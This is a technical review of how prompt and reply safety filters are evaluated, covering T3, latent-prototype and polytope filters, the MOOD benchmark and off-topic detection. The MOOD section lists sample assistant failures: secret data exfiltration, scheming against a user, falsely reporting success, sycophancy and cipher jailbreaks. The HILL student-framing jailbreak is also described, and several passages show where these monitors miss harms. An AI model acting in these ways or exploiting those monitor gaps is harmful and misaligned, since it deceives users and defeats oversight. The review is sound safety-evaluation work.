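| Source of harmful prompts | AUROC | Published FPR@95 | Lowest for a competitor |
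| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HR violations | 0.998 | 0.4% | 74.2% (Llama Guard 3-1B) |
| Code violations | 0.995 | 1.0% | 36.2% (CIDER) |
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson | 0.991 | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| CivilComments | 0.968 | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| OR-Bench | 0.934 | 25.2% | 14.8% (Llama Guard 3-1B) |
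| WildGuardMix, test portion | 0.888 | 36.6% | 59.9% (CIDER) |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% | 66.9% (Llama Guard 3-1B) |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3-1B) |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

The Gaussian mixture version does somewhat better on the hardest tests, with 78.5% on BeaverTails and 81.4% on XSTest. Its 22.2% on OR-Bench is T3's best figure on that test, but is still worse than Llama Guard's 14.8%.

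T3 does best on hate speech, toxic comments and violations of specialized policies. The hate speech and toxicity datasets include OffensEval and Davidson, which are collections of Twitter posts, and CivilComments, which contains comments from news sites. T3 does worst on BeaverTails and XSTest, where the harmful prompts are mostly plain questions that people might ask a chatbot. The operator of a general chatbot mainly needs protection against questions like these.

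### Detecting harm or detecting the source

In most of these tests, the harmful prompts come from a different collection than the safe ones, which are held-out examples from the sources T3 trained on. A filter could therefore score well on OffensEval by recognizing tweets, or on the code test by recognizing code, without learning anything about harm.

The obvious control is to run T3 on harmless tweets, harmless code and ordinary HR questions. If it flagged those nearly as often as the harmful ones, the high scores would mostly reflect where the text came from. Ganguly and colleagues don't report such a test. They conclude that harmful content has a "consistent geometric signature", but any text from outside the reference collection might have the same signature.

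One experiment in Trust The Typical makes this worry more serious. It used mathematical problems as the safe data and texts on philosophy, literature or cooking as the outliers. Nearly every method, including those that had failed on harmful prompts, separated the two almost perfectly. This would be useful for an assistant that should discuss only mathematics, but the outliers were harmless, so the result shows that the methods can detect a change of topic, not that they can detect harm.

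T3 already reaches an AUROC of about 0.90 when trained on as few as 1,000 safe prompts. A thousand prompts can hardly represent everything that people legitimately ask a chatbot, so the filter probably relies on coarse differences between the collections of prompts.

The results across languages have a similar problem. The one-class version has an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in 14 languages, and Ganguly and colleagues describe its training data as English. If the safe test prompts were also in English, a filter that flagged every Japanese prompt would get an excellent score for Japanese.

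WildGuardMix would have allowed a fairer test, because it contains both harmless and harmful prompts. Ganguly and colleagues report results for it in an appendix, but they took the safe prompts from their usual sources. They also counted a WildGuardMix prompt as harmful if it was labeled either harmful or adversarial. Some of the adversarial prompts are harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so T3 got credit for flagging some legitimate requests. It still let through 36.6% of the prompts counted as harmful. In the table's caption, they rank T3 above the guard model WildGuard, but the table has no row for WildGuard.

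OR-Bench is the main exception, since its safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark. But for this test, Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts. T3 had therefore seen thousands of benign look-alikes from the same source as the test, and nothing suggests that the competing guard models had. The result suggests that an acceptable-region model can learn to accept look-alikes if the builder collects enough of them. It doesn't show how many look-alikes the general version of T3, trained on ordinary instructions, would refuse.

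### Help from the rest of the batch

Recall and coverage depend on a test prompt's distance to the other prompts in its batch. In the toy example, the unusual prompt at 10 had a recall of 0.25 and a coverage of 1. Adding a second unusual prompt at 11 shrinks the ball around 10 so that it no longer reaches any reference prompt. Recall and coverage then both drop to 0, although the prompt at 10 has not changed.

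This probably helped T3 in the benchmarks. Many prompts in a collection of harmful prompts resemble one another. If T3 processes them together, they have close neighbors in the batch, so their balls are small and contain few safe reference prompts. A real attacker's prompt might arrive in a batch of ordinary requests. Its ball would then be larger and more likely to contain safe reference prompts, so the prompt would look more typical.

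The same effect can make a harmless prompt look unusual. If someone else sends a nearly identical prompt, at 1.6, the ball around the prompt at 1.5 shrinks to a radius of 0.1 and contains no reference prompts. The recall for the prompt at 1.5 then drops from 0.75 to 0, and its coverage drops from 1 to 0. This might happen if a class of pupils all asked about starch on the same evening.

Ganguly and colleagues tested how much each pair of measures contributes on four sets of harmful prompts.

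| Measures used | Depends on the test batch | Published FPR@95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision and density | No | 20.8% to 34.9% |
| Recall and coverage | Yes | 0.1% to 3.9% |
| All four | Partly | 0.1% to 1.6% |

Most of T3's accuracy evidently comes from recall and coverage, the two measures that depend on the batch. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that each measure captures something different and that T3 needs all four. But an operator who wants a prompt to always get the same verdict would have to drop recall and coverage or fix the comparison batch in advance. With precision and density alone, T3 misses between a fifth and a third of the harmful prompts, if the published figures are miss rates. These four tests also seem easier than the main ones, since the full version's figure on RealToxicityPrompts is 1.6% here and 16.7% in the main results.

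Ganguly and colleagues propose a deployment in which the batch would be small. They built T3 into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and had it check up to 32 unfinished replies at a time. T3 increased the total generation time by 1.5% for 500 prompts and by 6% for 5,000. This is a small slowdown, although the language model in the test had only 125 million parameters. The experiment measured only speed, so it is unclear how well recall and coverage work in batches of 32.

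### Comparisons with other filters

Ganguly and colleagues describe T3's 2.0% on OffensEval as a 37-fold improvement over the best baseline, the guard model DuoGuard, at 75.2%. But their own results include lower figures for PolyGuard (53.2%) and Perspective API (51.7%). The improvement over Perspective API is about 26-fold, which is still very large. On Davidson, they compare T3's 3.5% with DuoGuard's 61.7%, an 18-fold improvement, but Perspective API has 10.7%, so the improvement over it is threefold. They probably chose DuoGuard because it had the highest AUROC among the guard models, but Perspective API's AUROC was higher.

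Some competitors, including Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard, also have an FPR@95 of 100% on nearly every test. These models answered only "safe" or "unsafe", and Ganguly and colleagues converted Llama Guard's answers into a few fixed scores. Suppose such a filter flags 6% of safe prompts. It can let at least 95% of them pass only by letting every prompt pass, so its FPR@95 is 100% even if it catches every harmful prompt. The definition in the paper's text would create the same problem for a filter that catches 94% of harmful prompts, which could reach 95% only by flagging everything.

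For Llama Guard 3-1B, Ganguly and colleagues also calculated a score from the probability of each answer. With this score, the model's figure fell from 100% to 70.0% on OffensEval and to 36.0% on HarmBench, well below T3's 58.5% on HarmBench. The other yes-or-no models might also have improved if scored this way.

Results in another appendix cast doubt on how robust T3 is. Ganguly and colleagues repeated the toxicity tests with larger embedding models to check that their original choice hadn't put competing methods at a disadvantage. Those methods still performed poorly, but T3 got much worse. The one-class version's figure on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to 41.1% with a 4-billion-parameter embedding model and 39.8% with an 8-billion-parameter one. T3 may have used one embedding model here instead of three, which could explain part of the change. The result is still hard to reconcile with the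 suggestion on their conference poster that T3 is "future-proof" because operators can swap in better embedding models.

No independent group seems to have published a replication of T3 yet. The most useful replication would score prompts one at a time and include harmless prompts from the same sources as the harmful ones.

### Curated data and hybrids

Ganguly and colleagues discuss one clear failure, on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of paired chatbot replies in which people marked one reply as better. In this test, the preferred replies counted as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and all the other methods had an AUROC of about 0.5. The two replies in a pair can differ by a single word, and the preferred replies include plenty of toxic text, such as lists of profanities.

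Trust The Typical contrasts this with HILL, a jailbreak method that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions, starting with phrases like "I am studying chemistry". T3, trained on 1,250 prompts from Dolly, separated 46 HILL prompts from 250 other Dolly prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. The paper concludes from the two results that T3 works when the safe data represents safe use and fails when that data contains harmful patterns.

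The HILL result is encouraging, but all the safe prompts again came from the source that T3 trained on. T3 may have flagged the HILL prompts for their student framing, which is probably rare in Dolly. A better test would include honest questions in the same form, such as one from a biology student asking how enzymes break down starch.

Ganguly and colleagues also seem not to have followed their own advice about curation. In the main text, they list three sources of safe prompts and state that none of the data is harmful or toxic, but the appendix lists a fourth source, HH-RLHF, with an equal share of the 40,000 examples. If the appendix is right, a quarter of the reference collection came from the dataset they blame for T3's failure. This might explain some of the poor results on BeaverTails and XSTest, because T3 would treat harmful questions like those in HH-RLHF as typical. Retraining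 T3 without HH-RLHF would be an easy way to test this.

Trust The Typical also replies more broadly that every safety method depends on its training data, and that guard models also fail on unfamiliar sources. For harmful requests that closely resemble safe ones, it recommends using T3 to screen out unusual prompts and a model that can reason about intent to judge the borderline ones.

Trust The Typical tried one simple way to add reasoning. A language model wrote a safety analysis of each prompt, and T3 embedded the two together. On OR-Bench, the Gaussian mixture version's figure rose from 22.2% to 32.7%, probably because the analysis made borderline safe prompts look more like harmful ones. This failure isn't strong evidence against a true hybrid, in which the second model would give its own verdict.

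### Regions learned from harmful examples

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that also divides a model's internal space into safe and unsafe regions, but uses harmful examples as well as safe ones to do so. The filter, called the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (formerly the Latent Prototype Moderator), uses the numbers that a chatbot's own language model computes at the last token of a prompt. In each layer, it averages these numbers separately over safe and harmful examples to get two prototypes. It then uses Mahalanobis distance to determine which prototype a new prompt is closer to, and combines the results from the most informative layers.

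With the language model OLMo2-7B, this filter had an average F1 of 90.2 on eight benchmarks, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard and 79.6 for Llama Guard 3. Its F1 on XSTest was 96.9. T3 did little better than guessing on XSTest, but the two tests used different safe prompts and measures. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that the filter flags about 1% of benign prompts, though the rate was higher on the harmless prompts in WildGuardMix. When they made a Llama model refuse every flagged prompt, harmful replies to harmful prompts fell from 36.2% to 15.5%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.5% to 5.9%.

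This filter measures distance to safe examples, but it doesn't block unfamiliar inputs by default. Suppose the safe prototype is at 0 and the harmful one is at 4. A prompt at −20 is far from both but closer to the safe prototype, so it passes. Because both classes share one covariance matrix, the boundary between them in each layer is flat, like a straight line separating red and blue dots on a sheet of paper.

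The filter still transfers to new collections better than two simpler methods that use the same internal numbers. It also needs only about 1,000 training examples to be competitive, so an operator could update it quickly for a newly discovered harm.

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, enclose the safe region with flat boundaries and call the result a Safety Polytope. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), a follow-up paper, writes the region compactly as all points z for which

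φₖ · z ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K

z is the model's internal representation of a text, φₖ is the direction that boundary k faces, and ξₖ is the boundary's position. A text counts as safe only if it is on the right side of all K boundaries. Training moves the boundaries so that safe examples are on the right side of all of them by some margin and each harmful example is on the wrong side of at least one.

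Harmful examples determine where most of the boundaries in this definition go, although it sounds like an acceptable-region model. Completely enclosing a region in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 flat boundaries. Chen and colleagues tried at most 60, using models with 1,536 or 4,096 internal dimensions. In the version that works directly on those dimensions, the safe region therefore extends without limit in some directions, and an unfamiliar harm passes if it lies in one of those directions.

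The boundaries also came to resemble a list of harms. Chen and colleagues trained them using only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", but when they examined how individual boundaries responded to particular words, one responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying.

As a detector, the Safety Polytope was slightly less accurate than an ordinary neural network of similar size. On Ministral-8B, for example, it classified 90.8% of test examples correctly, compared with the network's 92.9%. It did better at steering, which means changing the model's internal numbers during a reply to bring them back inside the safe region. Chen and colleagues trained it on the three most effective attack methods for each model and tested it on nine. For Ministral, the attacks' average success rate fell from 55.8% to 3.3%, so the protection extended to methods it hadn't trained on.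 However, the steered model often produced incoherent text under attack.

Trust The Typical also tests the same region as a plain filter that refuses any prompt outside it. On MMLU, a harmless multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, two of the three models kept their scores. Ministral's fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, presumably because the filter refused many of the questions.

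## The MOOD benchmark: adding novelty detection to a guard model

Ganguly and colleagues recommended pairing a novelty detector with a model that can judge intent, but they didn't test a true pairing. Feng and colleagues tested a simple pairing in May 2026 with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). They trained guard models on a restricted set of harms, then tested them with and without novelty detectors on seven kinds of failure kept out of the training data.

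### Keeping the failures out of the training data

This kind of test is hard to run on an off-the-shelf guard model. Developers train these models on large safety datasets, often unpublished, so a tester can't tell whether a kind of harm is new to the model. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran into this problem when testing ten public guard models. Qwen3Guard, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks correctly but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Young suspects that benchmark prompts had leaked into the training data. But many of the new prompts used professional disguises, such as a corporate or research setting, so they may have been harder.

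Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models from general-purpose language models in the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. They took the training prompts from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset on which T3 failed. To check that the training data didn't contain the seven failures, they described each one and had a language model flag the conversations that matched. It flagged between 0.3% and 7.8% of the training conversations, depending on the failure, and they attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes. It flagged at least 92.8% of the conversations in the test sets. They also found that the training and test conversations overlapped enough in length and reading level that a detector couldn't pick out the test conversations by those alone.

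The audit covers only the safety training. As in Islam and Surdeanu's experiment, the text used to pretrain the underlying language models probably described many of these failures, though without safety labels.

### Mostly bad replies, not bad requests

| Test set | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | A user asks in a simple cipher how to sabotage an airliner's navigation, and the assistant answers |
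| Missing tools | The assistant announces that it has created a playlist, although the attempt returned an error |
| Hidden tool calls | Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant also secretly emails out the user's data |
| Insecure code | The assistant writes a web app that lets outsiders tamper with its database |
| Scheming | The assistant's written reasoning contains a plan to lead the user into danger |
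| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant congratulates a user who boasts of 13 murders |
| Controlling | The assistant tells a user to lie and make a scene to return a purchase |

In six of the seven sets, the problem is in the assistant's reply, and the request is often innocent. Only the jailbreak set tests harmful requests, and even there the monitor also reads the reply. MOOD therefore provides only indirect evidence about a filter that must judge a request before the main model answers.

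The jailbreaks are also mostly familiar harms in an unfamiliar form. The guard model had probably learned to flag plain requests about sabotage, but not requests in cipher. The fraudulent parking messages present a new harm in ordinary wording. Insecure code is perhaps the closest match among the seven sets, because it looks like any other code except for one dangerous detail.

### Perplexity, distance and a weighted sum

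The first of the two main novelty detectors uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the perplexity of a text with T tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

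Researchers first tried perplexity against jailbreaks generated by computer search, which often contain gibberish. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a filter that flagged only prompts with higher perplexity than every plainly worded harmful request in AdvBench. It therefore caught none of those requests, but it caught all of the gibberish attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, for malicious instructions hidden in emails, perplexity worked extremely well against unreadable attacks and poorly against readable ones. The paper warns that perplexity might also flag harmless code, web addresses and mathematics.

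Perplexity is better at detecting a new style than a new topic. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), the perplexity of a model trained on movie reviews distinguished them from business reviews with an AUROC of 0.987. The perplexity of a model trained on news from five categories detected news from other categories with an AUROC of only 0.602. An ordinary classifier's confidence was better at detecting the new news categories (0.789) than the business reviews (0.575).

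For their first detector in MOOD, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on safe conversations and scored each new conversation by the model's average perplexity on it. For the second, they fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the guard model's activations (its internal numbers) at the last token of each safe conversation, then scored each new conversation by its Mahalanobis distance from that distribution.

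They combined the detectors with the guard model by a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score

With both detectors, the novelty score was the average of their rescaled scores. The weight λ is needed because distances typically range from 50 to 100, while guard scores are much smaller. The following numbers are invented, with λ set to 0.1.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score |
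| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar and harmless | −4 | 60 | 2 |
| Familiar and harmful | 3 | 60 | 9 |
| Strange and harmful | −1 | 90 | 8 |
| Strange and harmless | −4 | 95 | 5.5 |

The guard model alone, with a threshold of 0, flags only the familiar harm. The combined score, with a threshold of 5, also flags the strange harm, but it flags the strange harmless conversation too.

A larger λ would catch more strange conversations. But distance also varies among ordinary conversations, and if λ were too large, this variation would outweigh the guard model's output. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar harms, with the threshold always set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. They used no unfamiliar failures to choose λ, so it isn't tuned to the harms that the system is supposed to discover.

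### What the detectors caught

The table gives recall for the guard model based on Gemma 2 9B at a false positive rate of 1% on familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | Guard model alone | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
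| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7% with both detectors. That average includes the familiar harms in the first row. Over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the averages are

guard model: (46.3 + 0.6 + 2.8 + 0.0 + 37.1 + 49.9 + 82.7) / 7 = 31.3%

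with both detectors: (70.0 + 0.7 + 2.2 + 0.6 + 51.4 + 59.9 + 89.7) / 7 = 39.2%

So the system caught fewer unfamiliar failures than the headline figures suggest, although the improvement is slightly larger, at 7.9 points instead of 6.9. Jailbreaks account for over two-fifths of that improvement. The public MOOD Bench leaderboard lists higher recall on missing tools than the paper does, at 17.4% instead of 2.7% with the distance detector and 6.6% instead of 0.7% with both detectors. Its figures for the other test sets nearly match the paper's.

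The guard model caught 90.8% of familiar harms but almost none of the failures involving tools or code, a clear example of a harm list failing on harms outside its training data. The novelty detectors barely helped with these failures. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so a short anomaly barely changes it. In one test conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator, but few of the tokens are surprising. *Baseline Defenses* also describes a version that averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result. That version might detect a short anomaly, but Feng and colleagues didn't try it.

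The distance detector has a different weakness. Feng and colleagues found that the activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. The detector gained the most, proportionally, on sets that fell far from this line, such as insecure code, but for the model they plotted, the insecure code result rose only from 0.0% to 3.2%. The guard model never had to tell secure code from insecure code in training, much as the image network studied by Li and colleagues never had to tell cats from dogs.

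The distance detector also benefits from harmful examples. Feng and colleagues fitted the distribution only to safe conversations, but they took the activations from a guard model whose training included harmful ones. Average recall on the seven sets was 38.1% with those activations but 32.1% with activations from the original language model, barely above the 31.3% for the guard model alone. Training on some harms evidently helped the detector catch others. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Feng and colleagues compared six ways of extracting activations on the unfamiliar sets and used the best one in their main results.

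The benefit also shrank at a stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, using both detectors raised the average that includes familiar harms from 33.7% to only 35.5%. Feng and colleagues report no results at the much lower false positive rates needed for rare harms.

MOOD reports no results for perplexity or distance without the guard model, in either the main text or the appendix, so it doesn't show how well a pure acceptable-region model would do. The closest result is for a language model that rated its own uncertainty about each conversation. Used alone, it caught 7.1% of the failures on average across the seven sets. The released software, also called MOOD Bench, can run each detector separately, so getting the missing results should be easy.

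### Larger models and more varied harms

A developer could instead try to improve a guard model by making it larger or training it on more kinds of harm. Feng and colleagues tested both. The table shows average recall on the seven unfamiliar sets, calculated from their results. For the last column, they trained a separate guard model for each test set, adding the other six sets to the training data.

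| Base model | Guard model alone | With both detectors | Trained on the other six sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Feng and colleagues emphasize that adding detectors to the smallest Qwen model improved recall more than making the guard model about 20 times larger. The table narrowly supports this for Qwen (29.9% against 28.5%). But the smallest Gemma model with detectors did worse than the largest without them, and detectors barely improved the largest Gemma model. Feng and colleagues suspect that this model was poorly trained, since they used the same training settings for every size.

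They concluded that more varied training data helps with some failures but not reliably. Some of the test sets are similar, so a model trained on hidden tool calls, for example, will do better on missing tools. To account for this, they also trained six guard models, each with only one of the other sets added, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. If variety itself improved generalization, a single model trained on all six sets should beat this combination. With Gemma 2 9B, the single model was clearly better on scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and hidden tool calls (40.7% against 23.5%), and about equal or worse on the other sets.

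This comparison puts the single model at a disadvantage, because each of the six models may flag a different 1% of familiar safe conversations. Together they could flag up to 6%, while the single model flags 1%. An operator will also care more about how much recall improves than about why. In all six rows of the table, the guard model trained on more harms did better on average than the one with novelty detectors.

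The two approaches helped with different failures. With Gemma 2 9B, the detectors did better on jailbreaks (70.0% against 61.2%), while the extra training did much better on scheming and on both kinds of tool failure. They performed about equally on sycophancy and controlling, and both failed on insecure code. They might work better together, but Feng and colleagues don't report testing this. The extra training also depends on examples related to the new failure, and the data may contain none for an unforeseen harm.

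Once somebody can describe a failure, catching it may not require retraining. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities. They asked it whether a conversation showed a particular failure, such as sycophancy, using one template and a short description of the failure. Without training on any of the 31 benchmarks, Jev reached a median AUROC of 0.886. More specific questions added almost nothing. This task differs from MOOD's because the question names the failure in advance, and AUROC can't be compared with recall at a 1% FPR. But the result suggests that for many failures, the main difficulty is anticipating them.

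### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The 1% false positive rate applies only to safe conversations like those in training. Feng and colleagues also tested unfamiliar safe conversations, using Swahili translations that included a knock-knock joke.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Guard model alone | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With distance | 98.4% |
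| With both detectors | 97.8% |
| With distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The distance detector flagged nearly all of them. If only 1% of a chatbot's harmless conversations belonged to groups like this, the number of false flags would almost double. Out of 1,000,000 harmless conversations, the system would flag about 9,900 of the 990,000 familiar ones and 9,840 of the 10,000 unfamiliar ones.

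Guerin, Delmas and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor basis for designing safety monitors, and the Swahili result illustrates this. Many of the jailbreaks use ciphers or make-believe, so the detectors may have been reacting to the disguise rather than the harmful content. Harmless cipher puzzles and role-play would have tested this, but Swahili was the only unfamiliar harmless set. Some of the improvement on jailbreaks, from 46.3% to 70.0%, might therefore come with a high rate of false refusals on harmless puzzles and role-play.

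Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the examples behind the distance detector. The share flagged fell to 7.6%, and average recall on the test sets stayed at 44.8%. This fix takes little effort and doesn't require retraining the guard model.

Twenty examples can have such a large effect because Mahalanobis distance depends on how much the examples vary. Suppose the detector has 10,000 English examples with a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 30 units away in that direction. Adding 20 Swahili conversations raises the variance from 1 to about 2.8, which reduces the distance to Swahili conversations from 30 standard deviations to about 18. Distances barely change in directions where the two languages don't differ, which would explain why recall on the English test sets didn't drop.

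By the same logic, the repair would make a harmful conversation in Swahili look more ordinary, so the system would depend more on the guard model to catch it. The guard model flagged none of the harmless Swahili conversations, which could mean that it can tell harmful Swahili conversations from harmless ones or that it rates anything in Swahili as safe. Feng and colleagues didn't test harmful conversations in Swahili, so it's unknown how many more of them the system would miss after the repair.

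The repair also requires someone to notice each wrongly blocked group, confirm that its conversations are harmless and collect examples. Feng and colleagues knew which group to add because they had chosen Swahili for the test. The operator of a general chatbot would have to find each group through complaints or by reviewing flagged conversations, and there could be many, including speakers of other languages, people who write in dialect and specialists with unusual jargon. Large groups would probably be noticed quickly. But a small group may produce few complaints, perhaps in a language that nobody on the support team reads, and some people will stop using the chatbot without saying why.

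## Single-purpose assistants: when the permitted subject is small

A bank's assistant should be much easier than a general chatbot to protect with an acceptable-region model. The bank can write down what the assistant is for, and a customer who wants something else can usually get it elsewhere. Off-topic requests are also far more common than severely harmful ones. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tested filters on 200 real queries to a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about cash management, and 46 of them were off topic. At that rate, about 97% of the flags from a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be correct.

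Suppose three customers write to a bank's assistant. One asks whether overpaying a mortgage shortens it. Another wants a poem for a retirement party. The third has fallen behind on a mortgage and asks how to hide freelance income from the lender to qualify for lower payments. A filter that checks the subject should pass the mortgage question and stop the poem. But it will probably also pass the request about hiding income, because that is about mortgages too.

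### Requests outside a list of known intents

Older assistants sorted each request into one of a fixed set of "intents", such as checking a balance, and then ran the matching action. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset, now called CLINC150, to test whether such a system detects a request that fits none of its intents.

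Paid crowd workers wrote 22,500 queries for 150 intents in ten areas, including banking, travel and cooking. Some of the 1,200 out-of-scope queries were workers' mistakes, written for one intent but matching none. Workers wrote the rest in response to prompts based on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. Only about 69% of the queries written from these prompts were out of scope, so the researchers had to check them carefully against the 150 intents. The resulting queries resemble what a real user might try, such as "how are my sports teams doing".

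| Classifier | In-scope queries given the right intent | Out-of-scope queries caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, rejecting low-confidence answers | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT, "out of scope" class with 100 examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, "out of scope" class with 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Rasa, "out of scope" class with 250 examples | 90.9% | 66.0% |

Rasa, an open-source toolkit, had the best result of any system, at 66.0%. Wrong rejections count as errors in the middle column, so BERT wrongly rejected fewer than 4% of in-scope queries. Larson and colleagues worried more about missed out-of-scope queries, because a missed query gets an irrelevant answer, while a wrongly rejected one only leads the user to try again.

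Researchers still use CLINC150, for example in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026), but detectors have improved. On Banking77, a set of queries covering 77 banking intents, one configuration in *DROID* (2025) achieved an F1 for unknown intents of 94% when a quarter of the intents were known and 86% when three-quarters were. The lower score is more impressive because, if all intents are equally common, labeling every query unknown would score about 86% in the first case but only 40% in the second.

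*Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) found that language models were much less reliable at detecting unsupported requests within the same field as the supported ones than requests from another field, such as asking a bank for a TV show. The banking test supports 50 of the 77 intents and uses 27 similar ones as the unsupported requests, according to *Domain Adaptation in Intent Classification Systems* (2024). *Trust The Typical* achieved its near-perfect separation of mathematics from cooking and literature on the easier kind of test, whereas a request about hiding income from a lender belongs to the harder kind.

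### Comparing a request with the assistant's instructions

Modern assistants usually have a system prompt, the developer's instructions for the job. Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, built a filter that uses these instructions as its description of acceptable use. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes the filter, a classifier trained to read a system prompt and a user's prompt together and estimate the probability that the user's prompt is off topic. An operator can therefore change the permitted subject by editing the instructions, much as Llama Guard's operator can edit its list of harms.

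A new assistant has no users yet, so GovTech had GPT-4o write the training data. The model produced over 2 million pairs of system and user prompts, half on topic and half off topic, including very short prompts and prompts in several languages. Chua and colleagues used a small part of this data to train two classifiers, a cross-encoder that reads both prompts as a single text and a bi-encoder that turns each prompt into an embedding before comparing them.

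On 17,201 held-out pairs, the cross-encoder had 99% precision and 99% recall, which implies a false positive rate of about 1%. The bi-encoder had 99% precision and 95% recall. Measuring the similarity of the two embeddings, without training on the task, caught only 42% of off-topic prompts at the chosen threshold. A system prompt and a question are different kinds of text, so their embeddings may not be close even when the question is on topic.

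GPT-4o also wrote the test pairs. The classifiers did nearly as well on pairs written by other language models, but those were also artificial. GovTech has used the filter internally since September 2024, though Chua and colleagues report no error rates from that use.

The JPMorgan test suggests that real queries can be much harder. Lakara and colleagues also used synthetic data, but tried to make it realistic. One language model wrote off-topic queries, another tried to tell them from real customers' queries, and the system used the second model's explanations to improve the first model's instructions. The researchers then trained a small model, Gemma-3-1B, on 250 of these queries and 250 real on-topic ones.

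| Filter | Accuracy | Average F1 over the two classes | Implied off-topic queries caught | Implied on-topic queries flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained Gemma | 76% | 0.66 | about 22 of 46 | about 24 of 154 |
| GPT-5.2 with written instructions | 72% | 0.45 | about 2 of 46 | about 12 of 154 |
| Untrained Gemma | 77% | 0.44 | none | none |

The last two columns are calculated from the published scores. The trained filter missed about half of the off-topic queries and flagged roughly 16% of the legitimate ones. It was slightly less accurate than a program that passes every query. The same method worked much better for detecting prompt injections (attempts to override an assistant's instructions), with an average F1 of 0.92.

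GPT-5.2 could surely recognize a request for a poem, so probably either most of the 46 queries were close to the chatbot's subject or the labelers drew a boundary that the written instructions didn't convey. The sample is small and comes from one chatbot, but its queries were real, so it is a better guide to deployment than the 99% on synthetic pairs.

### Training or instructing the assistant to refuse

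An operator can also make the assistant itself refuse off-topic requests. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several ways to do this. In one experiment, they permitted mathematics and programming tasks and trained Mistral-7B to reject six other kinds of task. They then tested it on further kinds it hadn't been trained to reject.

| Method | Permitted requests refused | Trained off-topic kinds refused | New off-topic kinds refused |
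| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt only, no training | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning on example refusals | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Separate classifier on internal states | 4% | 100% | 93% |
| Circuit Breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |

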